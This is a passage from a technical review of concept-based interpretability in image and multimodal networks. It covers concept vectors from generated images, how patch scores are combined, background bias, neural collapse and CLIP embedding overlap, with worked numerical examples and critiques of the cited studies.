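| Generator | Concept vectors, real and generated | CLIP, real and generated images | CLIP, among generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 | 0.541 | 0.673 | 0.858 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.539 | 0.706 | 0.911 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.588 | 0.708 | 0.876 |

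Concept vectors from real and generated images agree only partly, and the agreement varies widely between concepts. Depending on the generator, the cosine was between 0.71 and 0.87 for "honeycombed" but between 0.16 and 0.31 for "cast iron". The average cosines are also slightly lower than the 0.62 between standard vectors and vectors from false positives, which are images that merely fool a classifier. Vectors from real and generated images may therefore be no more alike than standard and false-positive vectors, although the networks and methods differ.

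These cosines don't show which vector is closer to the concept direction, because vectors from real images also have errors. Some of the disagreement must come from sampling, but the real and generated vectors for each concept were computed with the same negatives, which raises their cosine similarity.

The generated images are also less varied than the real ones. The average CLIP similarity among real images of a concept is 0.743, well below the values for generated images. Astolfi and colleagues computed vectors from pairs of non-overlapping subsets of a concept's images and found that the cosine between the two vectors rose with the size of the subsets. At every size, the cosine was higher for generated images than for real ones. Judging vectors by their stability would therefore favor the generated images, although their stability comes partly from leaving out much of the variety that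 the concept has in real photographs.

The choice between real and generated example images also changes the explanations built on the vectors. Astolfi and colleagues measured a concept's importance, meaning how much it contributes to a classifier's prediction. For "cast iron" and the class "waffle iron", the importance was 0.13 with real example images and 0.03 to 0.04 with generated ones. They also edited images of each class to remove the concept, which should lower its importance. The average drop was 0.031 with vectors from real images and between 0.013 and 0.016 with vectors from generated ones. The drops varied a lot between cases, and some edits may have failed to remove the concept. But both kinds of vector were tested on the same edited images, so failed edits alone can't explain why the average drop was about half as large with vectors from generated images.

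## What is lost when a whole image is scored as one vector?

Most layers output a separate vector for each of many positions in an image. Even with a perfect concept vector, researchers have to combine these position vectors to get one cosine per image. How they combine them matters most when the concept fills only a small part of the image.

### Three ways to combine the positions

Flattening joins the vectors from all positions end to end, which is how Kim and colleagues got 131,072 numbers from the 8 by 8 grid in Inception v3. Averaging the 64 vectors instead leaves 2,048 numbers.

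A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch with a token. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch. In each layer, the class token takes in a weighted mix of information from the other tokens, a step called attention. Its final activations represent the whole image.

With flattening, the concept vector has a separate slice for each position, and the dot product adds up how well each position matches its slice. With averaging, the same 2,048-number concept vector applies at every position, and the overall dot product is the average of the dot products at each position. A small object therefore counts in proportion to its area. In a class token, a patch counts in proportion to the attention it gets, which can be much more or less than its share of the area.

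### Five striped patches in a hundred

Suppose an image has 100 patches and 5 of them are striped. Let v and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where v is the "striped" direction. Each plain patch has the activation vector b, and each striped patch has 0.8v + 0.6b. The cosine with v is 0.8 for a striped patch and 0 for a plain one.

Averaging the 100 vectors gives 0.04v + 0.98b, whose cosine with v is 0.04. The stripes are just as clear as before, but 95 plain patches outweigh them. The cosine rises as the stripes cover more of the image:

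| Striped patches out of 100 | Cosine of the average with v |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.80 |

A threshold chosen on close-ups of striped fabric would therefore miss a zebra in the distance. This is the dilution described earlier, except that here the diluting content comes from other parts of the image.

The background affects the score too. Suppose the plain patches all differ, so that their vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are the non-striped parts of the striped patches. The average vector is then shorter than it is when the background is uniform. Its projection onto v is still 0.04, but its cosine with v rises from 0.04 to 0.38. The same five striped patches therefore score nine times as high in a cluttered street as on a uniform lawn.

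Flattening doesn't cancel anything, because each position keeps its own numbers. If the concept vector treats all positions alike, the flattened cosine is 0.04 for both backgrounds. For a class token, the result depends on attention. Suppose, as a simplification, that the class token is a weighted average of the patches. The cosine on the lawn is then 0.45 if the striped patches get half the weight, and 0.008 if they get 1%.

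Another option is to score every patch separately and keep the highest score. In this example that gives 0.8 whether 5 patches are striped or all 100. But patch scores are noisy, and the highest of 100 noisy scores can be high by chance. Suppose patch scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, around a mean of 0 for plain patches and 0.8 for striped ones. If each method's threshold is set to wrongly flag 2.3% of plain images, the highest score detects 99.7% of images with five striped patches, and the average score detects 50%.

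The average does better than the highest score when a concept is faint but covers the whole picture. If haze raises every patch's score for "hazy" by 0.1, with the same noise, the average detects 99.9% of hazy images at the same false-positive rate, while the highest score detects only 13%.

### Does the direction change with size?

Averaging would lower the score of a small object even if its patches looked exactly like those of a large one. A network might also represent small and large objects differently, in which case no single vector would fit both.

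*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) tested this for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and an object detector, Mask R-CNN. For each body part, Schwalbe trained a linear classifier to detect the part at each position of the grid. In AlexNet and VGG16, she also trained separate vectors on people far from the camera, at middle distance or close. In the best layers, these vectors had cosines above 0.7 with the vector trained on people of all sizes, and the "far" vector differed most. Training on one size category could even make detection worse for that category.

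Schwalbe concludes that the representations are mostly independent of size. The detection results support this better than the cosines do. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and the images for all sizes included those for each size, so some similarity was automatic. If the conclusion holds for other concepts, most of the effect of size on a whole-image cosine comes from combining the positions into one vector, and a single concept vector can still work for separate patches.

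### How flattening ties a vector to a position

A flattened concept vector can unintentionally encode "striped on the left" instead of "striped". If every striped object in the probe set is on the left, only the slices for the left half of the grid are trained on stripes. In the example above, suppose the vector has equal "striped" slices at the 50 positions on the left and zeros on the right. An image with its five striped patches on the left gets a cosine of 0.06, which drops to 0 if the same patches are moved to the right.

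Nicolson and colleagues showed that this happens in trained networks. They call a concept vector spatially dependent if its dot product is higher for every image that has the concept in one location than for every image that has it in another. To see which positions a vector relies on, they split it back into its slices and computed the length of each.

For the computer-drawn shapes, one probe set had red objects anywhere, one had them only on the left, and one only on the right. For a network trained on ImageNet, the striped images had parts greyed out so that the stripes appeared only at the edges or only in the middle. The slices were long roughly where the concept had appeared and close to zero in some other regions. With unrestricted probe sets, the slices had similar lengths across the grid.

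That evenness is an average over several vectors. Nicolson and colleagues note that individual vectors may still depend on position, with the differences cancelling out across training runs. Small probe sets make such dependence likely. If 50 images each have stripes at 5 of 100 positions chosen at random, a given position has no stripes in any image with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Around eight of the vector's 100 slices would then have no stripes to learn from. An alignment score usually relies on one such vector, so these gaps would not average out.

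They also trained a network on classes that depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the TCAV scores were high for "striped left" and "triangle left", but the scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors. The position information in these vectors therefore matches a distinction the network uses. This can help when studying whether a network treats the two sides of an image alike, but it causes errors when testing whether an image contains stripes at all.

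Averaging removes the separate slices, so the concept vector can favour one position only indirectly, if the activations themselves encode position. Vision transformers typically give each patch information about its position, and Nicolson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that spatially dependent vectors exist in transformers too.

### Most patches of an object have ordinary scores

In the example with stripes, every striped patch scored clearly higher than a typical plain patch. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of single tokens with human labels for the same parts of an image or text, and finds that real patches are much less consistent.

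The experiments used three transformers: CLIP for images, Qwen3-Embedding-4B for text, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct for both. The images came from COCO (everyday scenes), Pascal (objects and their parts) and OpenSurfaces (materials such as wood and glass). The texts were student essays from PERSUADE, customer reviews of the El Capitan operating system, and Reddit comments from GoEmotions, with neutral sentences added around the emotional ones. CLEVR and iSarcasm, which are partly or wholly artificial, served as extra tests.

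The researchers made concept vectors in several ways, including averaging the tokens that show the concept and training linear classifiers on tokens. A token's score is its dot product with the concept vector. For each concept, they compared the scores of in-concept tokens, which are labeled as showing the concept, with those of out-of-concept tokens. They took the out-of-concept tokens only from images or texts without the concept, because attention can carry information about a dog into the patches of grass around it.

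The out-of-concept scores roughly followed a bell curve centred at zero. In early layers, the in-concept scores overlapped heavily with them. In deeper layers, some in-concept tokens scored much higher, forming a long upper tail, but many stayed within the out-of-concept range. On OpenSurfaces, the share of in-concept scores above the 98th percentile of the out-of-concept scores rose with depth and then levelled off. The average share peaked at only about 40%. So even at the peak, on average about 60% of the patches that people had labelled with a concept, such as wood, scored no higher than the 98th percentile of patches from images without that concept.

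Most images with a concept had at least one token above the 98th percentile, but many images without the concept would too. If an image has 100 tokens with independent scores, the chance that at least one is in the top 2% is 87%. A detector based on the highest score therefore needs a much higher threshold.

### Detecting a concept from its highest-scoring token

Goldberg and colleagues then tested how well different ways of combining the scores detect a concept in a whole image or text. For each concept and method, they chose the layer and threshold that worked best on validation data, then measured F1 on separate test data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that contain the concept) and recall (the share of images with the concept that get flagged). The table gives the results for Llama with linear classifiers, and the last column gives the results of asking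 Llama directly whether the concept is present.

| Dataset | Class token | Mean token score | Highest token score | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Pascal | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| PERSUADE | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| El Capitan | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| GoEmotions | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

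Using the highest score worked best on all six datasets, with the best average F1 in 47 of 48 comparisons across models and types of concept vector. It also did well on CLEVR, but on iSarcasm it came first in only one of eight comparisons. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the way they generated the surrounding text may be responsible, but they don't know the cause.

The class token sometimes does better than the mean. With CLIP and linear classifiers on COCO, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the mean and 0.79 for the highest score. CLIP is trained to match the class token's output with captions, which may explain why its class token represents the contents of an image better than Llama's does.

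The models have no class token for text, so on the text datasets the "class token" is the average of the token activations. Goldberg and colleagues trained separate concept vectors on these averages. The "mean token score" is also equivalent to scoring an average, but with a vector trained on single tokens. The vectors trained on averages did better on all three text datasets in the table, by 0.04 to 0.07, so when scoring averages it is probably better to train the concept vector on averages too.

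They also set the threshold so that only a chosen share of in-concept tokens would pass, to find out how much of the in-concept range is useful. For most concepts, F1 peaked when that share was 5 to 10% and fell as more tokens passed. Using 10% for every concept still beat the best alternative method on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was PERSUADE, where it scored 0.52 and the class-token method scored 0.55.

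They take the peak as evidence that only a few extreme tokens carry reliable information about a concept. But a peak at such a low share can also result from scoring each image by its highest-scoring patch. Suppose in-concept scores follow the same bell curve as the others, shifted up by 1.8 standard deviations. About 40% of them then exceed the 98th percentile of the other scores, as on OpenSurfaces, although there is no unusual tail. If images have 100 patches with independent scores, the concept covers 20 patches when present, and a fifth of the images contain it, F1 peaks when about 8% of in-concept patches pass the threshold. A lower threshold reduces F1 because more images without the concept have at least one patch above it, even though the in-concept scores below the best threshold still carry information.

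In this example, the mean would beat the highest score. A threshold on the mean halfway between the two groups would detect 96% of images with the concept and wrongly flag 4% of the others. Since the mean did worse in the real tests, something missing from this example must make the highest score work better there. It could be the long upper tail that Goldberg and colleagues observed, or errors shared by all patches of an image, which averaging doesn't remove. The measured distributions and the comparison with the mean are therefore better evidence for their explanation than the location of the peak.

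### How attention could produce a few very high scores

Goldberg and colleagues propose that attention creates the tail. A transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which updates every token by adding a weighted mix of information from all tokens. Suppose one head responds to "striped". Tokens with high "striped" scores then attend mostly to each other, so the head adds more "striped" to them. Tokens with low scores spread their attention more evenly and gain less, so the gap between high and low scores grows.

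In their equation, a token's score s rises by λ times a weighted average of all the scores, where λ is how strongly the head writes the concept. A token with score t gets a weight proportional to exp(γst), where γ is how strongly the head's attention depends on the concept. Take ten tokens, one with a score of 2, one with 1 and eight with 0, and let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. After one step the scores are 2.97, 1.57 and 0.30. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.39, and the gap between the second and the rest from 1 to 1.27.

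If this continues long enough, high-scoring tokens attend almost entirely to the highest-scoring one. They then receive almost the same addition, so the ratios between their scores approach 1. The proposed mechanism applies to the earlier stage, when the top scores are still increasing relative to the others.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The concept must be a single direction, and the head must both detect the concept and write it back along that direction, with positive strength. The main version leaves out everything else in the layer, including the other heads. An extended version allows limited interference, but guarantees growth only for gaps large enough to exceed it. The top gaps grow fastest only if the scores are already skewed towards high values when weighted by attention, and the theory doesn't explain where this skew comes from.

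Measurements in real models give the proposal some support. In every model tested, every concept had at least one head with the required alignment, and the median was six. Goldberg and colleagues also switched off heads and measured the gap between the top 5% of scores and those near the middle. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, switching off the most aligned heads first shrank the gap more than switching off heads in random order. This is good evidence that the aligned heads contribute to the gap within a layer, but weaker evidence that they account for the whole tail, which builds up over many layers.

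### Which of these results apply to cosines?

The scores in this study are projections onto the concept vector, scaled by a constant that depends on the vector's length. Goldberg and colleagues normalised and centred each layer's activations before computing the scores. They say the score corresponds to a cosine when the concept vector is made by averaging and the activations are normalised to length one. But the main results use linear classifiers, and centring can change the activations' lengths again, so the F1 values and thresholds don't apply directly to cosines.

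Averaging is also a problem for cosine similarity, since a small object adds little to the average vector whichever score is computed from it. The cosines of in-concept and out-of-concept tokens are also likely to overlap. A token whose activations hardly move along the concept vector will have an ordinary cosine unless its activation vector has an unusual length.

It is less certain that the long upper tail would remain with cosine scores, because cosines can't exceed 1, which compresses the top of the range. Suppose three tokens extend 3, 6 and 12 units along the concept vector and 4 units at right angles to it. The gaps between their projections are 3 and 6, so the top token stands out. Their cosines are 0.60, 0.83 and 0.95, so the upper gap is now smaller than the lower one. The order stays the same here, but it can change if the tokens also differ in how far they extend in other directions.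 It would take a separate test to show whether the highest cosine detects concepts as well as the highest projection.

### Labelling the region doesn't remove the background

Training on labelled patches instead of whole images should help keep grass out of a "horse" vector, because the grass patches serve as negative examples. But a position in a late layer draws on much of the image, so the activations for a horse patch can still contain information about the field around it.

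Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested how much this matters in seven networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. They used 20 concepts from Pascal and 50 from a labelled part of ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier for each concept to mark the positions that show it. They then cut the objects out of test images and pasted them onto new backgrounds. To measure how well the marked region matched the true one, they divided the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover.

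The table shows how this measure changed on particular backgrounds, relative to its value on arbitrary ones, averaged over the seven networks.

| Concept | Field | Indoors | Garden or orchard | Road | Engine room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −1.9% | +8.4% | −2.5% | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Cow | +8.8% | −19.1% | +1.3% | +0.2% | −17.9% |
| Potted plant | +0.8% | +2.0% | −16.5% | +2.4% | −10.7% |
| Train | +14.8% | −22.8% | +0.6% | −4.9% | −32.5% |

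Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that the vectors often use the background as extra evidence for the object. The contrast between cats and cows indoors fits this explanation well, because the background type is the same and only the concept differs. Other results have simpler explanations. Engine rooms made nearly every concept harder to find, probably because they are full of detail that the classifiers mistake for objects. Gardens and orchards contain plants, so a "potted plant" vector that responds to them may be detecting something close to its concept. Boats matched 14.0% better than average at the water but 18.0% better in fields, so the result at the water is poor evidence that the "boat" vector contains water.

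They also warn about animals on roads, which a driving system must not miss. The figures give this warning little support. For cows, horses, sheep and red foxes, the change on road backgrounds was between −0.9% and +1.2%. The larger drops on roads were for objects such as boats (−10.9%) and street signs (−9.7%).

Pasting random backgrounds into the training images as well made the vectors more robust, and one round of replacements gave useful results. Replacing backgrounds can remove a bias that comes from the probe set. But if the network itself represents a cow differently indoors, new training images can only partly compensate. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest treating any drop that remains after such training as a sign of bias in the network.

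## Is activation space organised by class?

Low scores for "striped" on photographs of zebras can't establish that the network's activation space isn't meaningfully organised by class, although that is one possible explanation. Each score compares one image with one direction and doesn't depend on where the other zebras lie. "Organised by class" also has several meanings, and the evidence is different for each.

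### Three claims that can come apart

Class closeness means that images of the same class lie closer to one another than to images of other classes. Concept closeness means that images sharing a concept, such as stripes, lie closer to one another than to images without it. Shared direction means that adding the concept moves every image's activations in the same direction, as a single concept vector requires.

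Any one of these can hold without the other two. The table illustrates this with four images in a two-neuron layer: a plain cat, the same cat with stripes, a plain shirt and the same shirt with stripes. Each column is a different possible network.

| Image | Only class closeness | Only concept closeness | Only shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cat | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Striped cat | (10, 1) | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
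| Plain shirt | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) | (10, 1) |
| Striped shirt | (−10, 0) | (0, 1) | (20, 1) |

In the class-closeness network, the two cats are 1 apart and about 20 from the shirts, but adding stripes moves the cat up and the shirt down. In the concept-closeness network, the two striped images are 1 apart and each is about 10 from its own plain version, but adding stripes moves the cat left and the shirt right. In the shared-direction network, adding stripes moves both images by (10, 0), but the striped cat's nearest neighbour is the plain shirt, which shares neither its class nor its stripes.

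In the class-closeness network, the striped and plain images have the same mean, (0, 0.5). The simplest method, taking the difference of means, therefore gives no concept vector, even though the classes are perfectly separate. Class closeness is also compatible with a low cosine. If every zebra image had the activations (10, 0) and the "striped" vector were (0, 1), all the cosines would be 0 even though the class would be as compact as possible.

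### Neural collapse

Training pushes a classifier to place images of the same class close together in its last layer, because moving all the zebra images to where the zebra logit is high reduces the training error. Papyan, Han and Donoho showed in 2020 how close together these images can get when training continues after the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. They named the result neural collapse.

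Suppose there are K classes, μ_c is the mean activation vector of class c, and m is the mean over all classes. As the network collapses:

- the activations of each training image approach the mean μ_c of its class;
- the vectors μ_c − m become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1);
- the classifier's weight vector for class c comes to point along μ_c − m;
- the classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

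Complete collapse would erase the differences within a class that many concepts describe. If half the freight cars stand on visible railroad tracks, but all freight cars have the same activations, they all have the same cosine with "railroad tracks". No concept vector or threshold could tell the two halves apart. The scores could still rank classes by how often tracks appear in them, so a test that compares class averages wouldn't reveal the problem.

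Complete collapse would also remove any semantic order among the classes. All pairs of class means would be equally far apart, so zebras would be as far from horses as from fire engines.

Concepts that follow class lines would survive, but with low cosines. Suppose k of the K classes are always striped and the others never are. After subtracting m from the activations, the cosine between a striped image and the difference-of-means vector is

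√((K − k) / (k(K − 1))).

With 25 striped classes out of 1,000, images from the striped classes have a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the concept vector, and images from the other classes have −0.005. With 100 striped classes, the score for striped images falls to 0.09. The score separates striped from unstriped classes perfectly in both cases, and the low values come from the way activation space is organised by class.

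Real networks approach this limit without reaching it, and it is defined only for training images. An image exactly at its class mean would get the right label, so any new images that the network misclassifies must lie away from their class means. Partial collapse would still fit the results of Aysel and colleagues, in which bird attributes were usually right for the species but the body part was located hardly better than chance.

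Earlier layers have to be different, because once a layer gives two images identical activations, no later layer can tell them apart. If the network detects tracks at all, its earlier layers must therefore distinguish freight cars with tracks from those without. *Beyond Scalars* gives some evidence of how late the change can come. It grouped image patches into clusters at each layer of several vision transformers and compared the clusters with ImageNet's class labels. In the transformer trained on those labels, agreement rose suddenly at layer 10 of 12, and the number of clusters rose with it.

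### Familiar, unseen and shifted classes

*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compared activations for 100 images each of cats, dogs and cars in the last layer before the logits of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. Images of the same class were closer to each other than to images of the other classes, whether measured by Euclidean distance, cosine distance or a distance that allows for variation within classes. Cats and dogs were also closer to each other than either was to cars.

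Their main measure compares an image's pattern of activations with the average pattern for a class. They divide an image's activations by their sum, which gives shares P(k) that add up to one, and do the same with the mean activations of the class to get Q(k). The difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ P(k) log(P(k) / Q(k)).

The divergence is zero when the two patterns match. If a class's activation is split equally between two neurons and an image's is split 80 to 20, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. Like the cosine, it does not depend on the overall size of the activations. It requires non-negative activations, which these layers produce.

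On average, images diverged least from their own class, and cats and dogs again had the most similar patterns. This is evidence for class closeness and against complete collapse, which would put all class means at equal distances from each other. But the test was easy because the three kinds of image are so different. The cats and dogs also appear to come from one collection and the cars from another, so some of the similarity between cats and dogs may reflect how people photographed them.

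Ponde and colleagues then tried microscope images and images of rangoli, a South Asian art form with geometric and floral patterns. Neither is an ImageNet class. Divergence within each of these groups was substantially higher than within cats, dogs or cars. The networks' predictions were also more scattered, with the five most common labels covering 37 to 63% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 89 to 99% of the familiar ones.

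They conclude that the networks represent unfamiliar concepts less coherently. That is plausible, but rangoli images may also vary more than cat images do. Comparing the same images in a network that had learned rangoli as a class would separate the two explanations. The higher divergence among rangoli images also doesn't show that images of the same class aren't close together, because rangoli images could still be closer to each other than to images of anything else.

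Two further tests compared images within a class. Turkish road images diverged more from the average pattern of Indian roads than other Indian road images did, though this may be due as much to the two datasets' cameras and viewpoints as to the countries. Standing cats matched the average pattern of sleeping cats about as well as other sleeping cats did. If this last layer represents cats in much the same way whatever their pose, a concept vector for "sleeping" would detect little difference between them there. But the KL divergence could also miss a small, consistent shift, so training a classifier to separate sleeping from standing cats would be a better test.

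Ponde and colleagues call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive", which is fair given that they used 100 images per class and two image networks. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar classes is still a reason to be careful with concept scores on new kinds of image, since most probe sets and thresholds come from familiar kinds.

### When a cat is closer to a dog than to another cat

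CLIP isn't trained on a fixed list of classes, so its image vectors are less likely to collapse. Several researchers have plotted histograms of the cosines between pairs of these vectors, one for pairs from the same class and one for pairs from different classes, and found that the two overlap heavily. Mistretta and colleagues argued in 2025 that the overlap arises because CLIP's training compares images only with text, which leaves the distances between images poorly calibrated.

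In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) reply that the overlap is normal and even desirable. A picture of a cat on a sofa has a lot in common with one of a dog on a sofa, and a network that represents the whole image should reflect that.

Classes can overlap heavily even when the image vectors contain perfect class information. Suppose every cat image has the vector 0.5c + 0.87u and every dog image has −0.5c + 0.87u, where c is a unit vector for "cat rather than dog" and u is a unit vector perpendicular to c that represents everything else in that picture. If the u vectors of two sofa pictures have a cosine of 0.8, a cat on a sofa and a dog on a sofa have a cosine of −0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.35. If sofa and snow pictures have perpendicular u vectors, a cat on a sofa and a cat in the snow have a cosine of only 0.25. The cat on the sofa is therefore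 closer to the dog on the sofa than to the cat in the snow, even though the projection onto c is 0.5 for every cat and −0.5 for every dog.

Herzog and Wang test their explanation by comparing SigLIP, which learns only from image-text pairs, like CLIP, with SigLIP2, which adds an objective that compares images with images. If the lack of that objective caused the overlap, SigLIP2 should have less of it, but the two models' histograms are almost identical. SigLIP2 differs from SigLIP in other ways too, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

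One experiment was also repeated on an old collection of cat and dog photographs. The table includes two versions of DINO, a family of models trained on images without text. Retrieval is scored by mean average precision, which is 100 when all images of the right animal rank above the rest. The last two columns give classification accuracy with one and 16 labelled images per class.

| Model | Retrieval from an image | Accuracy, 1 example | Accuracy, 16 examples |
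|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.1 | 84.2% | 99.7% |
| DINOv2 | 81.8 | 76.2% | 97.3% |
| DINOv3 | 84.3 | 80.2% | 97.8% |

CLIP did best throughout, so training only on image-text pairs can't by itself explain the imperfect retrieval. The rise from 84.2% to 99.7% is consistent with the class information already being present. One picture of a cat on a sofa doesn't show whether the cat or the sofa matters, but 16 pictures make this mostly clear.

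The strongest evidence that activation space is organised by class comes from a test that removes content unrelated to classes. Herzog and Wang found the directions in which the text vectors for ImageNet's class names vary most, then kept only the part of each image vector that lies along those directions. With a large version of CLIP, the average retrieval score over 13 image collections rose from 53.7 to 61.3. When they used the same method to retrieve driving images, the score fell by 2.3 points for weather and 1.0 for time of day, so the discarded part of the vectors also contained information about the images.

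Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They show that an image's cosines with as many text vectors as the space has dimensions are enough to solve for the image vector, so image-text cosines determine image-image cosines. This requires the text vectors to be linearly independent, not just different from one another. Small errors can also grow. With the text vectors (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), an error of 0.01 in the second cosine becomes an error of 0.1 in the image's second coordinate. And CLIP's training doesn't fix the exact image-text cosines. Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments don't completely rule out misalignment.

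The overlap is in one way a good sign for concept scores, because a vector that contained only the class would be useless for finding sofas, snow or stripes. CLIP's image vectors fail a strict test of class closeness partly because they still contain information that complete collapse would erase.

### One concept in several places

Concept closeness can fail when images of one concept form several separate groups. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network has to separate the four classes with flat boundaries, but its training doesn't require a flat boundary between the striped animals and the others. If tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, no such boundary exists.

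Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace the concept vector with a region. Their concept density at a point z in activation space is

ρ(z) = (1/N) Σ κ(z, z⁺) − (1/N) Σ κ(z, z⁻),

where z⁺ runs over the activations of N images with the concept and z⁻ over those of N images without it. The kernel κ measures how close two points are. A common choice is exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards zero as they move apart. The density is positive where images with the concept are more common nearby. In practice, a support vector classifier with the same kernel marks out the region, because it needs to store fewer examples.

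The method works where a difference of means fails completely. For a new striped cat at (10, 0.9) in the class-closeness network, with γ = 1, the probe set's striped cat contributes exp(−0.01), or 0.99, the plain cat exp(−0.81), or 0.44, and the shirts almost nothing. The density is (0.99 − 0.44)/2, or about 0.27. A new striped shirt at (−10, 0.1) gets the same density, although stripes move cats and shirts in opposite directions.

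Crabbé and van der Schaar trained both kinds of classifier on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and the bird photographs in CUB, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. On held-out examples, the regions were substantially more accurate than the linear classifiers, especially in the deepest layers.

This shows that a flat boundary fitted to 400 examples misses information that a curved one captures, but not that the concepts form a pattern like the square. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any grouping of 200 class means, provided that no mean is a weighted average of the others (allowing negative weights). The linear classifiers' errors on the birds may therefore come from scatter around the class means, or from having too few examples to find the right boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar also chose concepts with a clear link to the classes,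 so a flexible classifier could succeed by learning which species have white breasts.

They then computed the share of each class's images that fall inside a concept's region, and compared it with the share that humans labelled as containing the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. For TCAV scores, the correlations were only 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. But TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept rather than whether the concept is present, so the share of images on the positive side of a linear classifier would have been a fairer comparison.

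A flat boundary is sometimes enough. In a further experiment on prostate cancer records, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel, which gives the same kind of boundary as an ordinary concept vector. They used it to identify the cancer grades from a small network's activations, with 90 to 100% accuracy.

### Cars, trucks and buses

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, looked for separate groups by training one vector per image instead of one per concept. Given a photograph of a car and a mask marking the car's pixels, they trained a vector whose dot product with the activations is high at positions on the car and low elsewhere. Repeating this for many photographs gave them a cloud of "car" vectors whose shape they could study.

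The study covered six networks and 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals, using 3,212 masks from MS COCO. The clouds of vectors for cars, trucks and buses overlapped in every network. Buses also overlapped with trains, and cats with dogs. For more than 20% of vectors, the nearest neighbour belonged to a different category.

In DETR, a transformer that detects objects, the groups for cars, trucks and buses overlap. One cause was inconsistent labelling, with the same vehicle marked as both a car and a truck. Another was that "truck" covers vans, pickups and articulated lorries, some of which look more like cars than like other trucks. The network may be grouping vehicles sensibly in a way that doesn't match the labels, so neither cause is evidence of an error by the network.

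The measure of separation between two concepts is particularly sensitive to labelling errors. It divides the smallest distance between a vector of one concept and a vector of the other by the largest distance between any two vectors in the combined groups. A single van labelled as both car and truck makes the smallest distance nearly zero, however far apart the other cars and trucks are.

Single concepts also split into groups. In the two object detectors, "car" divided into nearby, middle-distance and distant cars, while the four classifiers had only the first two groups. People formed small groups by activity, such as skiing or surfing. The split by distance does not necessarily contradict Schwalbe's finding that representations of body parts are mostly independent of size, because vectors for different sizes can be fairly similar and still form separate groups, and because Mikriukov and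 colleagues set the threshold for dividing the cars by hand.

Some of the spread must come from the method. Each vector separates an object from the background of its own photograph, so it depends on both. Suppose one photograph shows a car on a street and another shows a car in snow. All car patches have the activation vector a, street patches have s and snow patches have w, where the three are perpendicular and equally long. The vectors for the two photographs are then roughly a − s and a − w, and their cosine is 0.5, although the network represents the cars identically. Mikriukov and colleagues use this sensitivity to background to retrieve similar scenes. With a cat beside a monitor as the query, the method finds other cats beside monitors. However, the same sensitivity means that a wide spread of vectors isn't direct evidence that the network represents the cars differently.

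They also tested how much is lost by using fewer vectors. The average of all the vectors for a concept marked objects less accurately than a single vector trained on all the images. Averaging within each group and then using the best-matching group did about as well as the single trained vector, or slightly better. If the groups were essential for finding the concept, using them should have given a larger advantage.

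### Are the groups curved?

A concept's activations could also form one connected but curved shape. For example, hues change gradually from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red, so their activations might follow a loop. Points on opposite sides of the loop would lie in opposite directions from its centre, so no single vector could represent "strongly coloured".

*Beyond Scalars* allows for such shapes by defining a concept as a manifold, a surface that may bend. To find these surfaces, it compresses the activations to at most 50 dimensions with a method that mainly preserves which points are neighbours. It then looks for dense groups of any shape and scores how strongly each patch belongs to each group.

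The test of this definition assumes that a layer should resemble the layers next to it more than distant ones. The table gives the share of layers that did, averaged over four vision transformers, under different assumptions about the shape of a concept.

| Assumed shape of a concept | Patch tokens | Class token |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Round cluster | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Curved surface | 0.95 | 0.90 |

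Curved surfaces did best on average. On patch tokens, however, round clusters came close, and single directions did best in one of the four models. The test also measures how smoothly a description changes from layer to layer, which is only indirectly related to the shape of concepts. The improvement over single directions is therefore better evidence for clusters than for curvature.

### Related concepts have similar vectors

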